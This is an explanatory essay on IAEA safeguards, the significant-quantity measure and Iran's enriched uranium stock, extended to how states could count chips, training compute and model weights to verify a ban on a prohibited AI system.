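The IAEA also uses measures that do not depend on the accuracy of the balance. Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can usually check the seal at the next visit instead of measuring the contents again. This also reduces the error in the balance, because the same value appears in the opening and closing inventories and any error in it cancels out. Cameras can record a fuel pond between visits. Some plants have automatic systems that compare the activities an operator declares with signals from the IAEA's own instruments, so inspectors can follow events in the process as well as the year-end total.

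At fuel fabrication plants, inspectors can also arrive at random and at short notice. The operator submits its data in near real time, and inspectors compare the latest declarations with what they find. This gives them a chance to check material that would have moved on before a scheduled inspection.

Kuperman and colleagues note that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for seals or cameras to cover. Companies' worries about trade secrets can also limit what inspectors see. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see equipment, much of it hidden behind walls and coverings, at its Resende enrichment plant, but the two sides reached an agreement later that year.

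The IAEA is right that a state would face a greater risk of detection than the annual balance suggests, but it is hard to say how much greater. In 1983 it acknowledged that it could calculate the detection probability for accounting but had no satisfactory way to calculate what cameras and seals added. Its 2022 glossary extends detection probability to actions such as random inspections, using how often inspectors carry them out, how long the evidence lasts and how likely inspectors are to recognise it. At a complex plant, some of these inputs have to come from expert judgement.

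Rokkasho was supposed to combine all these methods, and Lyman called its safeguards system state of the art. Yet in 2005 he had not seen any report claiming that the system would meet the IAEA's detection goals. The IAEA also shared a laboratory with the operator instead of having its own. Members of the system's design team said its success depended most on "open and full cooperation between all parties". Japan could offer that cooperation, but a government planning to divert plutonium would have strong reason to withhold it.

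## Converting a stockpile into numbers of weapons

Journalists and officials often divide a stock of nuclear material by the SQ and report the result as a number of bombs. The "nine atomic bombs" of plutonium missing at Tokai are consistent with this method, since 69 kg divided by 8 kg is about 8.6. The conversion is understandable, because few readers know whether 69 kg of plutonium is a lot. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues complained in 2012 that people who convert kilograms into bombs rarely explain their assumptions. They thought the result always exaggerated either the danger or the success in averting it, and that the worst mistakes concerned highly enriched uranium.

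### Total uranium and uranium-235

With HEU, many people divide the total weight of the uranium by 25 kg, although that figure is for the uranium-235 alone.

Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues gave two examples. The Economist reported an Israeli general's estimate that Iran's 100 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment would be enough for up to four nuclear weapons if enriched further to 90%. The White House announced the removal of more than 400 kg of HEU from over ten countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". Neither explained the calculation, but dividing 100 kg and 400 kg by 25 kg gives 4 and 16.

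The 100 kg in Iran contained only 20 kg of uranium-235, or 0.8 of an SQ. Further enrichment could not have made the general's figure correct, because it concentrates the uranium-235 without adding any. Even with no losses, enriching the stockpile to 90% would have left Iran with about 22 kg of uranium. The uranium the White House described included Soviet-made fuel enriched to 30 or 40%. If the average was 36%, as Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues assumed for illustration, 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or just under six SQs.

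The correct calculation for uranium at 20% enrichment or more is:

number of SQs = (kilograms of uranium × enrichment) ÷ 25

For uranium enriched to below 20%, the divisor is 75. The result is a poor guide to the number of weapons, because one SQ of low enriched uranium can yield up to about three SQs of HEU.

### The effective kilogram

Counting only uranium-235 treats 125 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment as equal to 28 kg at 90%, though a weapon-maker would much prefer the 28 kg. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues wanted to measure how many bombs a state could make from the material as it is, so they used the effective kilogram, which weights uranium by the square of its enrichment. For example, 10 kg at 3% enrichment is 10 × 0.03², or 0.009 effective kilograms. The U.S. Department of Energy's glossary entry *Effective Kilogram* also gives the rules for materials that are not weighted this way.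 Plutonium counts at its full weight. The multiplier is 0.0001 for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, and 0.00005 for thorium and for depleted uranium at 0.5% or less.

Squaring the enrichment has some basis in physics. On the figures Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues cite, the critical mass at 20% enrichment is about 14 times that at 90%, though the enrichment is only 4.5 times lower. The square of 4.5 is about 20, which is too high but closer to 14 than 4.5 is.

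By this method, Iran's 100 kg came to 4 effective kilograms, and the 400 kg in the White House's announcement came to about 52. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues compared these numbers with the 25 kg SQ and concluded that Iran had far less than one SQ and that the White House's total was just enough for two SQs. The comparison is their own, because the IAEA defines the SQ in kilograms of uranium-235, and INFCIRC/153 uses effective kilograms for other purposes, such as limiting how often inspectors may visit a facility.

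The choice makes a large difference at low enrichments. If one SQ were 25 effective kilograms, it would equal 625 kg of uranium at 20%, five times the official amount. That may be a fair estimate of how hard it would be to use the material without enriching it further, but anyone who publishes such a number should not call it a count of SQs. The number also doesn't rebut the general's claim, which was explicitly about uranium that Iran had enriched further.

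### Iran's uranium in June 2025

Iran has since accumulated a much larger and more highly enriched stock. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear facilities. At 60%, one SQ is 25 ÷ 0.6, or about 42 kg of uranium, so Iran had about 10.6 SQs. Dividing the total weight by 25 would give 17.6, and counting 25 effective kilograms as one weapon would give 6.3.

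The uranium was in uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg counts only the uranium, and the whole compound weighed about 650 kg. Someone who mistook 440.9 kg for the weight of the compound would get only about seven SQs.

Iran also had uranium in the same form enriched to lower levels. The table uses the top of each enrichment range, so the true values may be slightly lower.

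| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 at 20%, 0.5 just below it |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

The uranium at up to 5% contained more uranium-235 than the uranium at 60%, but it counts for far fewer SQs because its divisor is 75. The total of the last column is useful for planning inspections, but it is not a number of bombs.

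Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has said that the 60% stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 nuclear bombs if it decided to, but that this does not mean Iran has one (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). The article's summary calls the stock "weapons-grade material", although the article itself puts weapons-grade uranium at 90%. The Express Tribune (2026) more carefully reported that the stock was enough for 10 weapons "if further enriched".

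The SQ count does not assume further enrichment, because the IAEA classes all HEU as direct-use material. In practice, a state would probably want to enrich 60% uranium further so that each weapon would need less uranium, and some uranium-235 would then end up in the waste. If the waste contained 20% uranium-235, Iran would get about 250 kg of 90% uranium, or nine SQs. Enriching the waste again would recover some of the remaining uranium-235 but take more time.

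The count also does not measure Iran's ability to make the weapons. Iran would have to turn the hexafluoride into metal, and the IAEA reported that the strikes had damaged the uranium metal production area at Isfahan.

The IAEA chose the SQ to detect a state's first device, so multiplying it by ten also stretches it beyond that purpose. Once a state had built one or two weapons, it might lose less material or need less for each new one. Critics have also proposed lower values for the SQ, and by those values the same stock would make many more weapons. It is therefore reasonable to describe Iran's material as "about ten SQs", but calling it "ten bombs" gives only a rough idea of what Iran might do with it.

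### What the IAEA can still verify

Before the strikes, the IAEA knew the size of the 60% stock very well. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the rest from information Iran provided and the plants' past operation. The unverified 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, or about a fifth of an SQ.

On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of June, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. By September 2025 the IAEA had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of inspections, seals and camera images that lets it vouch for material between measurements.

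Some inspections resumed. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every facility that the IAEA considered unaffected by the strikes, except a power plant under construction that held no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. The IAEA disclosed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium.

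The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped again. In June the IAEA inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had no access to any other declared facility. The agency reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium.

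Little had changed by November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes a restricted IAEA report of 13 November, in which Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The IAEA's Board of Governors had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran replied that discussions on restarting inspections could not resume while the United States threatened further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

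Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near Isfahan. That may well be right, but it is much weaker evidence than the IAEA had in early June 2025. News reports still put the stock at 440.9 kg, a figure well over a year old. The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted any of it. It cannot calculate how much, if any, is missing, because it has no closing inventory to compare with its accounts.

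If inspectors return and find the containers intact, they can weigh them and take samples. Leaks or collapsed tunnels would make the results much harder to interpret. More than 42 kg of the 60% uranium (over one SQ) could then be unaccounted for even if nobody had diverted any.

### Breakout time

Estimates of how quickly a state could build a weapon also depend on how much material a weapon is assumed to need. Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) defines "breakout time" as the time Iran would theoretically need to produce weapons-grade uranium. The definition needs an amount, because a working plant could produce its first gram very soon. Analysts usually mean enough for one weapon, and often use the SQ or a figure close to it.

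In its simplest form, the calculation is:

breakout time = preparation time + (amount needed ÷ production rate)

Two published estimates of breakout time can differ even when the analysts agree about the enrichment plant, because they may assume different amounts of uranium are needed. Suppose a state needs one week to rearrange its plant, which can then produce weapons-grade uranium containing 5 kg of uranium-235 a week. The breakout time is six weeks if the amount needed is 25 kg of uranium-235, three and a half weeks if it is 12.5 kg, and about 11 days if it is the 3 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed. An analyst who means 25 kg of uranium at 90%, instead of 25 kg of uranium-235, gets five and a half weeks.

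The production rate depends heavily on the starting material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60% has only two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, so the plant has already removed nearly all the uranium-238 it needs to remove. A stock of 60% uranium therefore greatly shortens the breakout time.

Breakout time normally ends when the state has the enriched uranium, before it has made metal components or assembled a weapon. The IAEA's conversion time covers making those components but not enriching the uranium, so it cannot be used as an estimate of breakout time.

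The IAEA makes a rougher estimate of how long a state would take to obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal by different paths. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says that experts from member states helped the agency define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one SQ. The IAEA sorts the paths into those that take two years or less, between two and five years, and five years or more, and plans more frequent and intensive checks on the shorter ones. These categories are so broad that a modest change in the SQ would rarely move a path from one to another, whereas a breakout time measured in weeks is far more sensitive to such a change.

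For Iran, the main difficulty is now estimating the production rate. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran's three operating enrichment plants contained more than 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that separate uranium isotopes. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged those plants, and Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no sign of repairs, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran had also declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, and the IAEA still does not know its exact location. The IAEA also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them.

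Vindobona reported in November 2025 that experts considered Iran's breakout time extremely short. That is plausible if Iran can still reach its 60% uranium and has a working enrichment plant, perhaps a small hidden one. If it has no such plant, the breakout time includes the months or years needed to build one, and it makes little difference whether the analyst assumes a weapon needs 25 kg or half as much.

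## Choosing what to count for a prohibited AI system

Governments could check a ban on an AI system by counting the chips a state holds, the computation it uses for training, or the weights of its finished models. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Chips, computation and weights each have some of the properties that make plutonium and enriched uranium usable as measures of a nuclear weapon, but none has all of them.

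### Why nuclear material can stand for a bomb

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes acquiring this material as the hardest step, and designing and assembling the weapon as relatively simple. If design were the harder part, a state could hold tonnes of plutonium and still be far from a bomb, so inspectors would learn much less from counting the plutonium.

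The material is also hard to produce in secret because making it requires large, specialised plants, though states have sometimes hidden them. Inspectors can measure and track it fairly easily because, as Baker points out, it is relatively rare and emits radiation.

A less obvious property of nuclear material is that it has to stay in the weapon. A kilogram of plutonium in a bomb is missing from the store, and if the state puts it back, it no longer has the bomb. Inspectors who find every declared kilogram in place can therefore conclude that the state has no weapon made from any of it.

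Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a weapon. Cochran and Paine wanted to lower the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 1 kg, but nobody in that dispute proposed a few grams.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for basing AI verification on computing power, or "compute": it is necessary for the most advanced AI, detectable, excludable (governments can deny access to it), quantifiable and concentrated in few hands. These reasons cover most of what makes nuclear material a good stand-in for a weapon. But the Board does not claim that a chip used for one system can't be reused for another, or that a dangerous system requires a minimum amount of compute. Chips differ most from plutonium in these two respects.

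### Chips, training compute and weights compared

| Property | Nuclear material | Chips held | Training compute used | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes | Many to train a large model, far fewer to run one | For the original model, not for copies | Yes |
| Hard to produce unseen | Mostly | Yes, while few factories can make them | In one large data centre, less so across many small ones | Copying is easy to hide |
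| Measurable | Yes, with some error in bulk | Yes, by counting | Only with records or instruments | The file is, the number of copies is not |
| Tied up by use | Yes | Only during the run | Yes | No |
| Minimum set by physics | Yes | No | None known | One copy is enough |

Chips do best on production because so few companies can make them. The UN Board says one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each type of equipment on the export-control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A secret factory for advanced chips would probably be harder to build today than a secret centrifuge plant.

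Training compute is closer than chips to what governments worry about. Belfield explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it, whereas they can know the planned compute in advance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of the pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as a "proxy" for risk, though they say it is only sometimes a good one. They think it might be better to let developers proceed only with an approved safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but they chose compute because AI safety was too poorly understood for that. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building very powerful AI under current conditions. MIRI's *Summary* of their work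 calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capabilities.

The number of chips a state has limits how much computation it can do in a given time, which gives a rough idea of how capable a model it could train. The IAEA's measure is much more direct, since a state with 8 kg of plutonium has the main ingredient of a nuclear weapon.

It is also unclear what should count as training compute. Developers continue to improve a model after pre-training, and they can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may in future have to cover these later stages. If it counted only pre-training, a developer could stop pre-training just under the limit and call the rest of the work something else.

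### Why a number of chips needs a period of use

Plutonium and chips held are both stocks, but a chip is reusable. Training compute is a flow that adds up over time:

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of H100-equivalents, *r* is the full processing rate of one H100 (about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s), *u* is the share of that rate the chips achieve in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds.

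Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Belfield describes as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024, and chips achieve 40% of their full rate. One H100 then performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A state with 100,000 chips could finish it in 29 days, one with 10,000 chips in nine and a half months, and one with 1,000 chips in about eight years. All three could eventually break the agreement, so a limit of 10,000 chips is meaningful only if it specifies a time period. By contrast, 8 kg of plutonium is one SQ however long a state has held it.

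Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium. Like chips, centrifuges are reusable, and their output depends on how many there are and how long they run. The same centrifuges can also produce reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. Belfield similarly writes that governments could monitor a training run as they monitor enrichment. But inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium that goes in and sample what comes out. A data centre takes in electricity and data and produces a file, so inspectors there have no comparable material to weigh or sample.

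Inspectors can also conclude less from a complete inventory of chips than from one of plutonium, because chips can be reused. If all the plutonium is in the vault, none of it is in a bomb, but an operator could finish a prohibited training run and still have every chip in its rack the next day.

The number of chips in a country also does not show how much compute its developers use. The UN Board warns that developers can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which would let a country with hardly any chips carry out a large run. Inspectors would therefore need to know who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

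### A material balance for chip time

Chip time has the property that chips lack. An operator who spends an hour of a chip's time on weather forecasts cannot spend the same hour on training. Scher and Thiergart build on this with "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, and the operator then has to show that there are not enough chip-hours left over for a violation. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

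unverified chip-days = (number of chips × days) − verified chip-days

A data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents provides 7.3 million chip-days a year. The prohibited run in the example takes 2.9 million, or 40%. If inspectors can verify what the chips were doing for more than 60% of the year's chip-days, they can rule out such a run at this data centre that year. Verifying that share looks achievable. Inspectors would also have to add up unverified chip-days across years, since an operator could spread the run over two or three.

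Large stocks make this much harder. A country with a million H100-equivalents has 365 million chip-days a year, and the prohibited run would take 0.8% of them. Inspectors would need to verify more than 99% of the country's chip time. Reprocessing plants pose much the same problem, because a 1% uncertainty in a plant's annual accounts amounts to many SQs. Counting chips avoids the measurement error of bulk plutonium, but accounting for what the chips did can introduce an error of similar size.

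The comparison assumes a state could combine small amounts of unverified time from many places into one run. Developers normally train on chips in the same place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. One such group would need 19 months for the run in the example. Twenty groups would need about a month if they worked as efficiently as a single data centre, and longer in practice. Inspectors who checked only the largest data centres would miss all twenty groups.

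Inspectors would also need to count idle time, because a chip that the operator describes as idle may be in use. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the challenge does not show the inspector what the chip is computing.

### Taking an inventory of chips

An account of chip time can be no more accurate than the list of chips it starts from. Making that list is in principle the easy part, because inspectors can count chips. Baker notes that the IAEA already uses serial numbers to track fuel assemblies, and that a few American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties used them to track missiles. A hard-to-forge serial number makes it difficult to replace a missing item with a dummy.

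Belfield proposes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identity and track the chips' "flow and stock" from the factory to the data centre to destruction. It could begin with reports from TSMC, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Belfield expects random audits to be enough, since a large training run needs a lot of chips. If 10,000 chips are missing from a registered stock of one million, an inspector who checks 300 registered chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

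Inspectors would also have to decide which chips belong in the registry. MIRI's summary says most ordinary processors, and graphics chips made for uses outside data centres, are not yet powerful enough to need monitoring, but governments will have to revise the boundary as algorithms improve. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could leave nearly all chips out of the registry.

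Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. One of these tools is the Physical Inventory Listing, the itemised report of all nuclear material at a facility. Her equivalent is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data centre operator would confidentially list its chips, memory, data storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central authority with the power to demand the reports, not because the hardware is hard to list. Krawec says she is arguing neither for nor against an "IAEA for AI".

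Such reports would help even if some were false. Baker observes that a state required to declare quantities site by site has to tell a much more detailed lie, which one inspection may be enough to expose. Inspectors could also compare the reports with public information. Krawec proposes a database of AI news, patents, company statements and hardware shipments, and rates it highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

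Inspectors could use visits and cameras to confirm that chips stay where the inventory lists them. According to Scher and Thiergart, this could start almost immediately if states let inspectors in. Alternatively, servers in known places could send each chip a signal and time its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This method is vulnerable because the chip signs its replies with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

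### Chips sold before anyone was counting

A material balance needs an opening inventory, and nobody has a complete one for chips. Manufacturers' records could give a good estimate of how many advanced chips exist and identify who first bought them, but would not show where the chips are now, since companies resell them and smugglers move them across borders.

Estimates of smuggling are contested and vague. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that most assessments found some diversion of controlled chips but considered it relatively small and insignificant. Nine months later, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn cited reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Neither work gives a number of chips, and "small" and "large-scale" could describe the same number, since a quantity that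 hardly matters to a country's AI industry may be plenty for one prohibited run.

Suppose companies had sold five million H100-equivalents before the registry opened, and investigators could trace 98% of them. The other 100,000 chips could complete the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about a month if someone brought them together. An export-control official might be satisfied with tracing 98%, but an inspector checking a ban would be missing enough chips to break it many times over. Random audits of the registry would not help, because the missing chips are not listed in it.

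Stockpiled chips would still matter under a ban defined by a fixed amount of compute, because an old chip performs as many operations a day as it did when it was new. An unregistered stock would become less important only as the chips failed or as governments raised the limit. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones make them outdated within months or years. That is a good argument about commercial competition, where a company with old chips falls behind, but it is less reassuring for a ban of this kind.

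A registry that covered only declared chips would have the same gap as the IAEA safeguards that Iraq evaded, in what Baker calls perhaps the biggest failure in nuclear verification. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to help close that gap. They would also rather trace chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, which may be difficult to detect.

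### Checking what the chips have done

Baker makes a conditional case for chip-based verification. He considers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, and proposes building the means of verification into the chips, for example a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving signs. Inspectors would check that the chips and their logs were intact, and use the logs to see how the operator had used the chips. This deals directly with the problem of reuse, because inspectors would rely on a record of use as well as a count of chips.

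He compares the likely obstacles with those that nuclear agreements overcame. Companies and governments would worry about revealing secrets, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed nuclear weapon bases to each other. By his rough calculation, the direct costs of inspections would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

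Baker's optimism depends on two preparations, which he admits are "tall orders". Engineers have to develop secure, affordable hardware checks that protect secrets, and governments have to start early with a limited system that they can strengthen later. He also acknowledges that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons. His study shows that the political obstacles have precedents, but not that the hardware will work.

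Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to check an operator's register:

- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the recorded jobs and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or data.
- They could try to recognise training from outside, for example from power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a state that is trying to hide it.
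- They could restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. That would be enough for inference, the running of a finished model, but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training.
- They could attach a secure processor to each chip to record what is in its memory, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

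The slow link is the most interesting of these for counting chips because it changes what a chip can readily do. A chip behind such a link would be a little like low enriched uranium. The state could still misuse the chip, but it would first have to rewire the data centre, which takes time and which a camera might see. A table of significant quantities for AI could therefore set a larger quantity for restricted chips than for unrestricted ones.

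Scher and Thiergart judge that verifying the absence of large training runs is difficult overall, and that most of their methods need years of research first. The UN Board reports that experts disagree widely about checks built into hardware. The most optimistic expert estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

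### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no input that governments can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium, and its strategic value rises gradually.

AI clearly has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. But civilian use does not by itself rule out counting, since the IAEA spends most of its time on civilian material. The difficulty with chips is that their legal and illegal uses look so alike. A state has to take plutonium out of the civil fuel cycle to misuse it, but it can misuse chips by running different software on the same machines in the same building, because most chips that run models can also train them.

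Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI lacks a controllable input, though they accept that chips come closest to being one and that a few companies dominate their production. They expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, and more efficient algorithms to reduce the need for the best chips. They also describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get.

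This argument is stronger against some proposals than others. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import large quantities of advanced chips only if they accepted international safeguards. States would have little reason to accept that condition if they could buy the chips from other suppliers. Inspection depends less on a monopoly. The IAEA, for example, inspects enrichment plants in countries that built their own. If China made its own advanced chips and joined an agreement, inspectors could count them at the factory. More suppliers would mean more factories to watch and a greater risk that one stayed outside the agreement, but counting would still have some value.

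Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they reduce the compute a given capability needs. Belfield says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, distributed training advanced or larger training runs stopped producing better models.

Choosing a limit is harder for AI because its value increases gradually. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn see no comparable threshold for AI, though they allow that a future superintelligence might create one. Governments can still draw a line on a gradual scale, such as the conventional 20% line for enriched uranium. But that line helps inspectors look for a device that everyone can recognise, and an AI limit would not correspond to any such device.

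Stewart (2023) wrote in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world, and that states need to agree on what a threat is before they will act together against it. In 1967 the UN's experts could estimate the plutonium in a warhead because they knew what a warhead was. Nobody can work out how many chips a prohibited AI system would take without a similar description of that system.

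Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that government tests of new models will produce better evidence about specific risks. This answers Stewart's political point better than his technical one. Governments can agree that a technology is dangerous without being able to specify which system to ban. Tests could help if governments used them to define the system by what it can do, such as carrying out a particular kind of cyberattack. Someone would then have to estimate the minimum compute needed for that ability, with no equivalent of critical mass to start from.

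### Copies of a finished model

Other critics of an IAEA for AI object that AI is intangible. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, concluded that nuclear and AI technology are too different for the model to work well. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises an article which argued that AI is hard to safeguard like nuclear material because it is intangible. Belfield answers that the trained model may be intangible, but training it takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

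His answer is sound as long as every state that wants the prohibited model has to train it, but a state could instead get a copy of a model that has already been trained. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. In a CyberScoop article, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said, "All it takes is one person to leak the model." A company may also publish its weights deliberately. Horowitz and Kahn point out that many advanced models are at least partly open source and that companies have commercial reasons to distribute their models widely.

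Nuclear safeguards have no close equivalent to the theft of an AI model's weights. A stolen bomb design gives a state no plutonium, so the IAEA can still look for missing material. Someone who steals weights has the finished product, and because the original owner still has it, an inventory check would find nothing missing. The significant quantity of weights is a single copy, and inspectors cannot search every drive in a country to prove that there isn't one.

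Copies also make training compute harder to count. A developer who trains a published model further adds only a small amount of compute but benefits from all the compute used to train the original. An agreement would have to count the compute used for earlier versions towards the total, and inspectors would need a way to tell which model the developer started from.

Scher and Thiergart therefore want strong security to keep weights from leaving the data centres that hold them, and close monitoring of those data centres. That would take much better protection than companies had in 2024. Belfield reported that year that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. The two higher levels are meant to protect against attacks by states.

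A state that obtained a copy of the model would still need chips to use it on a large scale, so an inventory of chips would limit the damage somewhat. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. If 128 chips were enough, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of a group set up for inference, the state would need about a thousandth of the 100,000 chips that could train the model in a month.

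## Working out a significant quantity of chips

Inspectors can convert a limit on training compute into a number of chips with simple arithmetic. Choosing the limit is much harder, because nobody knows how much compute a prohibited system would take. The amount also falls each year as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

### From a training run to a number of chips

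Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the number of chips:

*N* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *u* × *t*)

The symbols mean the same as before. The formula divides the size of the run by the amount of computation one chip can do in the time available. At 40% of its full rate, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, or 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP over 90 days.

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore takes about 320 H100s for 90 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would need about 6,400 chips over 90 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which would need about 160,000. The companies may have used more chips for less time or fewer for longer.

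Chip speed adds only a little uncertainty. Developers can train in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's rate, and a skilled team might achieve 50% of the full rate instead of 40%. Together these changes reduce the estimate from 320 chips to about 130. A cautious inspectorate would use the lower number, since a state breaking the agreement could use the same methods.

The size of the run is much less certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. But as of October 2026, there was no known public estimate for that year's leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. If the growth had continued from Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP,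 or 800,000 chips for 90 days, but this is only an extrapolation. To base a limit on current models, governments would need the companies to disclose how much compute they used.

### Choosing the length of the run

The same run needs fewer chips if it can take longer.

| Training compute | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 90 days | Chips for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 960 | 320 | 80 |
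| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 19,000 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 480,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

Governments therefore have to choose the number of chips and the time allowed for detection together.

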